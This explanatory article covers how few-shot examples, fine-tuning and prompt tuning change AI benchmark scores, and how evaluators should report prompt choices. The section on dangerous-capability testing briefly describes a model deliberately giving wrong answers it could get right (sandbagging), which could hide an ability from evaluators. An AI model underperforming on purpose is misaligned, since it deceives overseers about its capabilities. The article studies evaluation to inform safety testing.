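Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it counts legs, but without examples it recalls the usual number instead in 80% of cases. It then gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of three-legged peacocks right, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98% of ordinary ones. If examples cut its use of recall to 30%, the figures become 63% and 93%. Its accuracy on three-legged peacocks more than triples and its accuracy on ordinary ones drops a little, although it is no better at counting.

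### Flamingo with 0, 4 and 32 examples

DeepMind's Flamingo provided the best-known early evidence that examples help multimodal models. Alayrac and colleagues tested it in 2022 with different numbers of examples, each an image or video with its text, and then fine-tuned the largest version on several of the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 0 examples | 4 examples | 32 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
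| VQAv2 (questions about images) | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.0 |
| HatefulMemes | 46.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 86.6 |
| VizWiz (questions about images) | 31.6 | 39.6 | 49.8 | 65.7 |
| MSRVTTQA (questions about videos) | 17.4 | 23.9 | 31.0 | 47.4 |

The prompts behind the "0 examples" column already contained two text-only examples, so the gains come on top of what those conveyed about the form of the answer. On these four benchmarks, 32 examples closed 44% to 59% of the gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores. Extra labels don't account for all of the remaining gap, because the team also gave the fine-tuned model higher-resolution images and trained its image encoder, which had been frozen until then.

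HatefulMemes shows how misleading zero-shot scores can be. The task is to decide whether a meme is hateful, so guessing would score about 50. Without examples, the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo scored 46.4, while the versions with 9 and 3 billion parameters scored 57.0 and 53.7. With four examples, the largest version scored 68.6, the highest of the three, while the other two scored 62.7 and 53.6. The zero-shot scores alone would suggest that the largest model was the worst at this task. HatefulMemes was one of the held-out benchmarks, so tuning on it doesn't explain the gain.

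Flamingo's few-shot ability depended on training data that included 43 million web pages with images and text in their original order. When the team trained the smallest version without these pages, its overall score with four examples fell from 70.7 to 53.4. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested seven models on three captioning benchmarks and also found that training on such interleaved data improves few-shot captioning. It found that instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses, can make a model rely less on the examples in its prompt. A model that follows written instructions well may therefore gain less from examples than Flamingo did.

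### Current models on pictures that break the rules

Current models can still gain a lot. Wang and colleagues tested five open model families on counting legs, naming colours and shapes, and judging directions and spatial relations. In 650 of their 1,160 main test images, the visible answer matched the answer a model's prior knowledge would suggest. The other 510 were counterfactual images, in which it did not, such as a stop sign edited into a diamond. Where possible, the few-shot examples covered the possible answers evenly, so that a model couldn't gain by copying the most frequent one. The team averaged the results over ten sets of examples.

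| Model | 0 examples | 16 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% | 9.7 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% | 15.5 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% | 30.3 |

Qwen3.5 ranked last without examples and third with 16. The gap between it and Qwen3-VL shrank from 26 points to five, so the zero-shot comparison overstated how much they differ.

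The team compared gains on counterfactual and ordinary images to test whether the models were learning only the answer format. If they were, the examples should help equally with both. The largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images from 16 examples, but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. In the counting task, the 32B version gained 32.6 points on counterfactual animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, much as in the peacock calculation. The 4B and 8B versions gained less, and shuffling the labels in their examples made little difference, so they were probably learning mostly the format.

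A further experiment used no examples. The researchers identified the parts of the image that the model represented as, say, "peacock", and stopped it from using those parts while it answered. Gemma-4's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less. This is good evidence that the model's zero-shot score understated its ability to count and that its expectations about animals interfered with its counting.

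The gains depend on the choice of images, since 44% of them contradict a common expectation. The same examples might add almost nothing on a benchmark of ordinary photographs.

### When examples lower the score

MMMU is one benchmark where examples didn't help. Yue and colleagues gave solved questions from the development split to two open models from 2023, Otter and OpenFlamingo. Otter's accuracy fell from 29.1% without examples to 27.6% with one and 25.8% with three or five, the same score as always choosing the most frequent option in each subject. OpenFlamingo scored 26.3% without examples, 25.6% with one and 25.9% with three. With 10,500 test questions, Otter's loss is too large to be chance, but OpenFlamingo's changes could be.

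Yue and colleagues concluded that open models were very weak at few-shot learning and that the questions may have been too hard for them. Both models scored so close to chance that we can infer little about stronger models from the result. But even a strong model may gain little from few-shot examples on MMMU, because one solved accounting problem rarely contains what is needed to solve the next.

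Examples can lower accuracy far more on easy tasks. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) tested models on sorting CIFAR photographs into four categories. Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94% of the time without examples and 38% of the time with 64 correctly labelled ones. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B fell from 72% to below the 25% expected from guessing. The models still wrote valid category names, so errors in answer extraction did not cause the drop. The severity varied between models. Most of those tested were small, with at most 11 billion parameters, but Rostami also found the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model of 2025.

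Rostami repaired the fault in an affected model by training a small add-on module (an adapter) for the layers that first combine information from images and text. An adapter of the same size in the last layers didn't work. After training on a single artificial task, the repaired model could also use examples in tasks it hadn't trained on. With 16 examples, its accuracy rose from chance level to 71% on CIFAR photographs and to 60% on pictures of clothing.

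Some models kept their scores when given extra examples but still failed to learn a new rule from them, so an unchanged score doesn't show that a model has understood its examples. A few-shot score is therefore not an upper limit on what a model can do, and it is sometimes lower than the zero-shot score. Evaluators can try several numbers of examples on validation questions and keep the number that scores best, but this selection introduces the same statistical bias as choosing a prompt.

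### Unequal preparation before the test

Developers can follow a rule against fine-tuning on the benchmark and still train on similar tasks. One model may have been trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions during instruction tuning and another on hardly any, yet both models' MMMU scores would count as zero-shot.

Further training on visual instructions doesn't always help. Yue and colleagues tested BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 with this extra training, on MMMU's test split. The larger versions scored 34.0% and 33.8%, respectively, and the smaller ones 31.0% and 30.6%. The training may have made so little difference because both models contain FLAN-T5, a language model that had already been instruction-tuned on text.

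Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect on a larger scale, though only in language models. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks during training, such as adding instructions and question-answering templates to the training text or choosing the data mixture by its benchmark scores. They regard this practice, which doesn't include training on the test questions themselves, as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

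They took 56 base models (models without instruction tuning) with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' reports began to mention such practices. The main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and the maths problems of GSM8K. Newer models might do better simply because of more computation, so the team fitted the equation

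$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computation used in training, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. Below the threshold *c*_e, models do no better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. The last term, *ε*, is random variation.

The advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After that, the difference was half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant.

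To check this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned only some copies of the older models. The fine-tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the untouched copies, roughly matching the newer models' earlier lead. Fine-tuning both groups then reduced the difference to 0.6 points.

Much of the effect on multiple-choice tests comes from the format. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer and older models were about equal. When the team listed the options and asked the models to pick one, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut their lead there from 6.8 points to 0.8. The newer models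 were mostly better at handling the multiple-choice format, and didn't necessarily know more.

This advantage remained even though the models' prompts included five solved examples for MMLU and GSM8K, 25 for ARC and ten for HellaSwag. For these base models, the examples were a poor substitute for training on the format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 maths problems can teach mathematics as well as a format. Equal scores after fine-tuning suggest that the newer models' original 19-point lead came from training that the older models could also have had. The lead was still real, since a model that has already learned this is more useful to anyone who runs it without fine-tuning.

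### Training every model before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt turned this adjustment into a general proposal in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). Every model gets the same training on a benchmark's training questions before it takes the test. They tried this with 61 language models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each model and benchmark, they trained with three learning rates and used a validation split to choose the best version.

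They measured how well two benchmarks agree on the order of the models with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs without the training and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest changes was for NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark whose average τ with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

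Fine-tuning could create this agreement artificially, so the team also ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted ordinary text, using documents from 2025 that none of them could have seen in training. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (average τ of 0.78), so fine-tuning probably reveals a difference that was already there. For instruction-tuned models, the average τ was only 0.51.

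The choice of benchmarks favours the method somewhat. Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining benchmarks are multiple choice, and only two require the model to write out its answer. Agreement might be lower on open-ended tasks.

The proposal could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a leaderboard as a game between developers who decide how much to train for the benchmark. It proves that current benchmarks produce games with no Nash equilibrium, so at least one developer can always gain by changing its own strategy alone. If evaluators tune every model before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by their underlying quality.

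The method would be awkward to apply to MMMU because the benchmark has no training split. Its development and validation sets together contain 1,050 questions, barely above the minimum of 1,000 training questions that Zhang and colleagues required, and training on all of them would leave none for choosing the learning rate. Many commercial models are also hard for outsiders to fine-tune. Both fine-tuning studies cover only language models, so the size of the effect on multimodal rankings could be quite different, although most of MMMU's questions are multiple-choice, the format that mattered so much on MMLU.

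### When light adaptation would achieve much more

A zero-shot score understates a model's potential most when the model's training contained little that resembled the test. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models that had been guessing often gained more than ten points from fine-tuning, while newer models improved comparatively little. Before fine-tuning, the older models beat chance on MMLU only if their training had used at least about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions lowered that threshold to 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much, and a model with 410 million parameters could then do what had previously taken one with 6.9 billion. The small models' low scores were partly due to a lack of practice with the format rather than a lack of knowledge.

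For a current model trained on many exam questions, a zero-shot score on another multiple-choice exam is probably much closer to what light adaptation would achieve. Adaptation has more room to improve scores on tasks with unusual labels or rules, and on images that contradict patterns the model learned in training. Qwen3.5's score rose from 44.1% to 74.5% with only 16 examples.

Examples are much less useful when the underlying skill is weak. Wang and colleagues tested counting on 450 drawings of 8 to 16 simple shapes, so that knowledge about animals could not interfere. Examples helped with some numbers and hurt with others, including 10 and 15. With only 50 drawings per number, chance may explain some of this, but the examples did not reliably improve counting. The team argues that models with missing skills need changes to their data, training or design. A large fine-tuning set might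 supply some of those skills, but the test would then measure what the model can learn rather than what it could already do.

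## When a tuned prompt overstates capability and when it reveals it

A score from a tuned prompt can be an accurate estimate of how well a model will do for a company that writes a good prompt for its product. The same score can be far too high as an estimate of what someone who types a question into a chatbot will probably get.

### Four claims and the scores that support them

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that evaluators should test a model with many prompt wordings and summarise the results to suit the intended use. An application builder might compare models by how well each performs with its best instruction, while a model's developer might care more about steady performance across all instructions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MM-INSTRUCTEVAL*, apply a similar idea to tasks that combine images with text, such as detecting sarcasm in a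 post. They tested 31 models with ten instructions each and measured best result, average performance and stability separately.

| Claim | Score that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | The best known prompt, scored on questions that played no part in choosing it |
| A typical user will get this accuracy | The average over prompts that users write, with common ones counting more |
| The model does this reliably | The worst sensible prompt, or the share of questions it gets right with every prompt |
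| Model A is better than model B | A common prompt, or an equally thorough prompt search for each model |

The best score from ten instructions is a lower bound on what a model can do on a dataset, provided the chosen instruction is tested again on fresh questions to remove the upward bias from picking the highest score. Yang and colleagues treat the best score as the model's upper limit, but an eleventh instruction might do better.

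How well an average score reflects real use depends on which prompts it includes. GPT-4o's trimmed mean on MMMU-Pro, for instance, includes prompts with threats, offers of tips and misspelled instructions in proportions that no group of users would produce. If a product adds the same instructions to every request, a single default prompt may represent real use better than any average.

To measure how reliably a model answers across prompts, an evaluator has to keep its results on each question as well as its overall accuracy with each prompt. Suppose a model answers the same ten questions with each of three prompts and gets eight, seven and six right. Its best score is 80%, its average 70% and its worst 60%. But the number of questions it gets right with all three prompts could be anything from one to six, depending on how much its mistakes overlap.

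### Rankings that change with the wording

A common prompt shows which model does better with that prompt, but another wording may reverse the order. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 16 open text-only models on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and the 11 largest of them on 15 harder tasks. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases of the instructions and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left roughly 200 per task. To measure how well the instructions agreed on the order of the models, they used Kendall's *W*:

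$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i}(R_i - \bar{R})^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

Here *m* instructions each rank *n* models, *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks, and *R̄* is the average of those sums. When all the instructions give the same order, *S* is at its largest and *W* is 1. If the orders are unrelated, the sums are nearly equal and *W* is close to 0. With this many instructions, *W* nearly equals the average rank correlation between pairs of instructions.

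Agreement across instructions ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder ones. Some of the disagreement is chance, because each instruction ran on only 100 questions and the standard error of a score could be as large as five points. The two groups may also differ because the team added an example of the expected answer format to every prompt in the harder tasks, which would have prevented some formatting failures. But the harder tasks also used fewer and larger models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the example.

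For 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two instructions under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. But 200 instructions make nearly 20,000 pairs, so the pair with the most opposed rankings is an extreme case and should be interpreted with some caution.

Models can rank differently by their best score than by their average score across prompts. On the simple tasks, models based on Meta's LLaMA matched those based on Google's T5 when each had its best instruction, but fell behind on average because they did poorly with many of the paraphrases. A company willing to search for a prompt could reasonably choose either, while one that lets its customers write their own should prefer the T5 models. The choice of prompt matters most when scores are close. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that small gaps between models on a saturated benchmark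 may be no larger than the effect of the prompt.

### The argument that tuned prompts overstate capability

Critics of prompt tuning can argue as follows:

1. Users have no labelled validation questions, so they can't find the best prompt for their own task.
2. The gain from tuning is specific to the benchmark.
3. Readers take "zero-shot" to mean that nobody tuned the prompt.

Readers will therefore expect an accuracy that they won't get. Ismithdeen and colleagues similarly write that carefully engineered prompts can obscure a model's true capabilities, and they use the trimmed mean partly to counter this.

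Most people who open a chatbot have no labelled questions, and a handful wouldn't help much, since five examples worked poorly for choosing prompts in the experiments by Perez and colleagues. But people can copy a prompt that an evaluator has published without needing any labels. A company that plans to process thousands of similar images can also afford to label a few hundred and run its own search.

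How much of the gain is specific to the benchmark depends on what the winning prompt changes. Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered one T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised a larger version's by 46%. Nobody could have predicted this from the meaning of the words, and there is little reason to expect the same swap to help on another task. Other changes work more widely. Yang and colleagues found that instructions laid out as a question followed by an answer consistently gave better results, although different models also did better with different prompts, probably because of their training.

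Some evaluators openly tune prompts for a benchmark. The SimpleBench team, whose text-only benchmark has over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, says it tried an engineered prompt "to optimize benchmark specific performance". This makes sense for a benchmark meant to show that people outperform models. A model given a weak prompt might score below people only because of the prompt, so the team has to give models a good chance before concluding that people do better.

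It is harder to establish what readers assume "zero-shot" means. Specialists disagree about whether the term permits choosing prompts on validation data, which the Flamingo team excluded and the MMMU team allowed, so other readers are quite likely to misunderstand it. Readers have often had no way to check how a model was prompted. Mizrahi and colleagues name the reports on LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini among those that did not disclose the instruction templates used in evaluation.

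A published prompt can also overstate a model's capability without any tuning, and forbidding prompt searches would not prevent this. With the benchmark's original instructions, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its average over the paraphrases on seven of the ten simple tasks. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that reliance on a single instruction may partly explain why some models seem less accurate in use than in formal evaluations.

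### The reply: poor prompts hide abilities

One defence of tuning is that a fixed template has no information about which traffic sign is in a particular photograph, so a model that reaches high accuracy on new photographs must be recognising many of the signs. A low score is weaker evidence that the model can't recognise them, because it may have recognised a sign but answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

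A tuned prompt reveals a model's capability only if the test questions are new and the prompt contains no guidance drawn from the test. If an evaluator has read the model's mistakes on the test and added a rule for telling two similar signs apart, the measured accuracy depends on that rule, and a user who doesn't know it will get lower accuracy.

Evaluators can check whether a low score comes from poor visual perception, missing knowledge or a bad format. Mesabah and colleagues checked this for the questions in their decision trees. They gave each model the name of a class without a picture and asked about its features, then asked the same questions with a picture and no name. GPT-4o was 9.5 points more accurate with the name than with the picture, LLaMA 12.6 and Qwen-VL Max 13.8. The models therefore often had the relevant knowledge about a sign or object but failed to find its features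 in the image. The researchers treat the gap as diagnostic, not as proof of a cause, because the two tests give the model different information.

To check the effect of answer format, they recorded how often their strict scoring program found no valid answer, then applied a more lenient one. The lenient program accepted number words, reordered labels and synonyms for shapes, but still rejected refusals and hedged replies. If accuracy rises a lot with the lenient program, the original score understated how well the model recognized what was in the images.

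A format failure still matters to a company whose software needs the answer as a single letter. The defence therefore works for claims about what a model can do, but less well for claims about how it will perform in a product.

### GPT-4o on exam questions and LLaMA on traffic signs

GPT-4o's results on MMMU-Pro fit well with the argument that a tuned prompt can reveal capability. Its score rose from 53.5% with the plain prompt to 66.2% with one that left room for reasoning. An evaluator could predict without labelled questions that this would help with college problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained about as much from a similar change.

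The better prompt is also closer to ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot for help with an accounting problem rarely tell it not to show its working. For GPT-4o, the default prompt therefore understates both what the model can do and what a typical user would get. The better prompt doesn't overstate the model's capability, because the gain doesn't depend on the quirks of the benchmark.

LLaMA-3.2's score on German traffic signs supports the critics much more strongly. The published prompt gave 37.1%, while the nine paraphrases averaged about 14% and none exceeded 23%. Adding descriptions of the classes and the image to the published prompt lowered the score to 23.5%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 12% on a sample of 100 images. A user who wrote a sensible prompt without testing it would probably get less than half the published accuracy.

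Yet the 37.1% is evidence of ability. Its standard error is 1.6 points, so luck with the 901 photographs can't explain its lead over the other prompts, and always naming the most common sign would score less than 6%. LLaMA can recognise far more signs than its average score suggests. If the other prompts mainly caused unreadable answers, the published score may be the experiment's best measure of LLaMA's visual ability.

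The prompt also affects a comparison with CLIP. Mesabah and colleagues tested a small CLIP model on the same photographs, using the template "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and it reached 18.9% accuracy. LLaMA is about twice as accurate with its published prompt but slightly less accurate on average over all ten prompts. Someone could choose between the two models with a modest number of labelled photographs. With 100, the standard error of the difference between LLaMA's best two prompts would be about six points. The true difference is about 14 points, so the test would usually find the best prompt.

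### Why tests of dangerous capabilities look for the best prompt

For most benchmarks, an inflated score misleads customers and an understated one is unfair to the developer. The consequences are different when evaluators test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by giving expert advice on a dangerous laboratory procedure from photographs. If a poorly chosen prompt hides that ability, the developer may release the model without adequate safeguards, whereas overstating it may lead the developer to delay a product or restrict it more than necessary.

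A simple calculation shows how unequal costs affect the decision. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Precautions are worthwhile when *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, which means when

$$q > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If missing the ability would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions make sense when the probability that the model has it is above about 5%. A low score with one default prompt will rarely push the probability below that threshold.

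Users will also search for prompts after release, and they far outnumber evaluators. If the true accuracy of prompts has a standard deviation of two points, as in the earlier illustration, the best of ten prompts would be about three points above the average and the best of 10,000 nearly eight points above it. Not every user has to search, because a successful prompt can spread online. An evaluator's best result is therefore a lower bound on what determined users may achieve, and fine-tuning or better tools could take them further.

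Public guidance follows this reasoning. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls on developers who sign it to minimise under-elicitation when they test for severe risks. It lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and additional computation among the ways to do this, and evaluators should at least match what people trying to misuse the model could realistically do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, advises evaluators to check failed attempts for easily fixed faults, such as a formatting mistake or a refusal, and to include a safety margin for improvements others might find later.

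Selection optimism at least errs on the side of caution here, although testing on fresh questions is still better. But even a thorough prompt search can't rule out an ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below chance when prompted to act as a careless student, so a model can give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. A model that did this without being instructed to might do it with every prompt an evaluator tried.

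### Humanity's First Exam

Unlike an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, someone who wants to leave a task to a model without checking the results needs more evidence than one good prompt or one success. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no rising steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

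The Google team used mistakes people posted on social media and a pilot set of 500 questions to identify separate skills, such as counting objects or following a rule exactly. It then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple, require no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to get the question wrong in at least one of four tries.

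The finished benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that, as Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains, change the wording, the objects or the layout. Kelly and colleagues compare a lenient score with a strict one. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each independent try, then

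$$\text{pass@4} = 1 - (1-p)^4, \qquad \text{pass}^4 = p^4$$

The lenient score, pass@4, is the chance of at least one success in four tries, and the strict score, pass⁴, is the chance of four successes. If each try has a 90% chance of success, the scores are 99.99% and 65.6%. For the main result, the strict score applies to whole families, so the model has to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, a total of 16 correct answers.

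| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families, lenient score | 100% |
| Families, strict score | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Astra's shortfall was equivalent to about ten of the 136 families. The standard error of its score could be as large as 2.3 points, so small differences near the top mean little. Weaker models had a much larger gap between their strict and lenient scores. Kelly and colleagues single out 12 models that all had lenient scores of at least 98.5%, but the lowest strict score among them was 18.6%.

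The best models' strict scores are higher than one might expect from their accuracy on single tries. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The actual average is 86%, so the errors are concentrated in a minority of families. A user who knew which kinds of question those were could check the answers to them and trust the rest more.

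Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers on the exam. Only 58% of the questions include images, so the models must have gotten those wrong at about twice the rate of text questions, or more. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of errors involved a position, direction or path and 23% involved counting. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text, so letting a model reason, which helped GPT-4o so much on college problems, is a less promising remedy here.

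Many of these failures are probably lapses by models that have the necessary skills, as the lenient score suggests, but repeated tries also reward guessing. A model that can't count the mugs but knows the answer is three, four or five has an 80% chance of guessing correctly at least once in four tries.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, so their 86% also doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions in general. This selection pushes scores down, much as keeping the best prompt pushes them up. The effect should be strongest for the five models used in the selection and weaker for newer ones. By contrast, *HumanSightBench* (2026), which presents 2,876 short-answer questions about images, argues that a benchmark should establish whether people can solve a task independently of how models perform on it. It also removes ambiguous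 questions and checks the visual evidence for each answer, so that fewer errors come from misunderstanding the task.

The strict score measures more than sensitivity to prompts, because a variant with different objects or a different layout may be harder to see. To measure the effect of wording alone, an evaluator would keep the image and the correct answer the same, vary only the instruction, and count the questions the model answers correctly under every wording.

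## How to report prompt choices

Readers can't tell what claim a score supports unless they know where the prompt came from. "MMMU 56.8%, zero-shot" could be the score from a prompt that the model's developers published long before the run, or the best score from two hundred prompts that a program tried on the same 900 questions. The evaluator knows which it was and can easily say so.

### What readers need to know

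The table lists the details to report and the mistake a reader could make without each one. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question.

| Detail to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt for each question type, and any system prompt | Expecting the same accuracy with other wording |
| Who wrote the prompt, and for what | Taking a prompt made for this benchmark for the developers' default |
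| Number of prompts tried, including discarded ones | Overlooking selection optimism |
| Labelled questions used in the choice | Believing that the result needed no labels |
| Benchmark version and split scored | Comparing validation with test scores, or four answer options with ten |
| Search effort for each model | Crediting a model with the benefit of a longer search |
| Temperature, token limit and reasoning level | Crediting the prompt with the effect of extra computation |
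| Tools and internet access | Taking a looked-up answer for the model's own |
| Answer extraction and share of unreadable responses | Confusing a formatting failure with a wrong answer |
| Number of runs and how they combine into a score | Comparing one attempt with the best of four |

Evaluators can easily lose track of how many prompts they tried, because they have little reason to keep failed attempts. The count alone can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether they wrote the prompts in advance or in response to the model's errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives guidance from nine countries and the European Union on automated tests of language models. It advises evaluators to record the settings they discarded and every change to a prompt, with the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can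 then see how the evaluators arrived at the final prompt.

The share of unreadable responses is the most that formatting problems could have lowered a model's score. If a model scores 56.8% and the scoring program marked 4% of its responses wrong because it couldn't extract an answer from them, perfect extraction would have given a score between 56.8% and 60.8%.

Evaluators should also name the company that ran the model for them. The Network warns that providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or less precise weights, which may change its abilities. It suggests checking for such faults by comparing results on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions with published scores. A set this small can reveal only large faults, because a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets three or fewer out of five questions right about a quarter of the time.

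Repeating runs with the same prompt does not show how much a score depends on the prompt's wording. Ismithdeen and colleagues ran the open models three times on MMStar, and the scores for each prompt had a standard deviation of less than 0.3 percentage points. But for one of them, InternVL2.5-1B, the trimmed mean over all the prompts was more than six points below the baseline score. An evaluator who runs one prompt three times may therefore report a stable score that would change by several points with another wording.

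### Four designs and their costs

An evaluator can fix one prompt in advance, use a common prompt for all models, tune a prompt for each model, or report results for every prompt in a sample. The costs below are for one model on MMMU, and the last two options use ten prompts each.

| Design | Responses needed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt fixed in advance | 10,500 | Accuracy with that prompt |
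| A common prompt for all models | 10,500 | The models' order with that prompt |
| Equal tuning on validation, then a fresh test | 9,000 + 10,500 | Accuracy after a search of that size |
| A sample of prompts, all reported | 9,000 on validation, or 105,000 on test | Average accuracy and spread over those prompts |

Fixing the prompt removes selection optimism only if the evaluator sticks to it. This is easier to verify with preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their plan before testing the model. Preregistration doesn't cover earlier prompt searches by other people. For example, a developer may already have tuned the default prompt on the benchmark.

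Giving every model the same prompt is simple and takes little work, but it can favour some models, as the plain prompt favoured InternVL2.5-38B over GPT-4o. According to the Network, evaluators should always mark answers in the same way for every model, but whether they should also use the same prompt depends on their goal. If they want to find out what each model can do, they will learn little about a model from a prompt that suits it badly.

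Equal tuning budgets can reduce the bias from tuning some models more than others, though it isn't obvious what should be equal. Trying ten prompts on each model can cost very different amounts, since Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task varied almost a hundredfold between models. Equal spending would allow many more prompts to be tried on the cheaper models. Human attention is even harder to equalise, because an evaluator who sees a famous model fail will probably look for a bug, but may accept the same score from an obscure one. Evaluators can at least report how many prompts they tried, which questions they used and whether anyone read the responses.

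Tuning also requires separate questions for the final score. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. Apart from the few exploratory questions, it recommends using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score as a starting point.

On a benchmark as small as MMMU-Pro, these proportions make the reported score imprecise. A quarter of its 1,730 questions is about 430, and at 56% accuracy the standard error on them is 2.4 points. If an evaluator instead picked the best of ten equally good prompts on all 1,730 questions and reported the winning score, that score would be one point too high on average, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between prompts. Its typical error, including both this bias and sampling error, would be 1.5 points. Choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same questions,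 though forbidden, would therefore usually give a figure closer to the model's true accuracy. However, the bias always favours the model and grows with the number of prompts tried, so such scores are a poor basis for comparing models.

The Network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more. On MMMU-Pro, an evaluator could tune on 300 questions and score on the other 1,430, which lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. If the ten prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points, the smaller tuning set reduces the real gain from choosing a better prompt by only about half a point. The evaluator could also average over repeated splits, as Zhang and colleagues do with SIREN.

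### Which prompts belong in the sample

Reporting accuracy across a sample of prompts avoids having to choose one, but the summary depends on which prompts are in the sample. The range from lowest to highest accuracy also grows with the number of prompts, unlike the range between fixed percentiles. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points, ten prompts will span about six points and a hundred will span about ten, even though the model is equally sensitive to the prompt in both cases.

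Someone also has to decide which prompts are reasonable. A developer benefits from leaving out wordings its model handles badly, while a critic may want to include them. The trimmed mean that Ismithdeen and colleagues use limits the influence of the most extreme scores, but whoever writes the 61 prompts still determines most of the result.

Evaluators can write a rule for which prompts to include before they run anything, for example that every prompt must permit reasoning and contain no false hints. They can also publish the score for each prompt, so that readers who disagree with the selection can recalculate the average. In the traffic-sign experiment by Mesabah and colleagues, leaving out the three prompts that mostly failed would raise Qwen-VL Max's mean by about ten points. Whether to leave them out depends on whether users would write prompts like those, which readers can't tell from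 the scores.

### PromptEval

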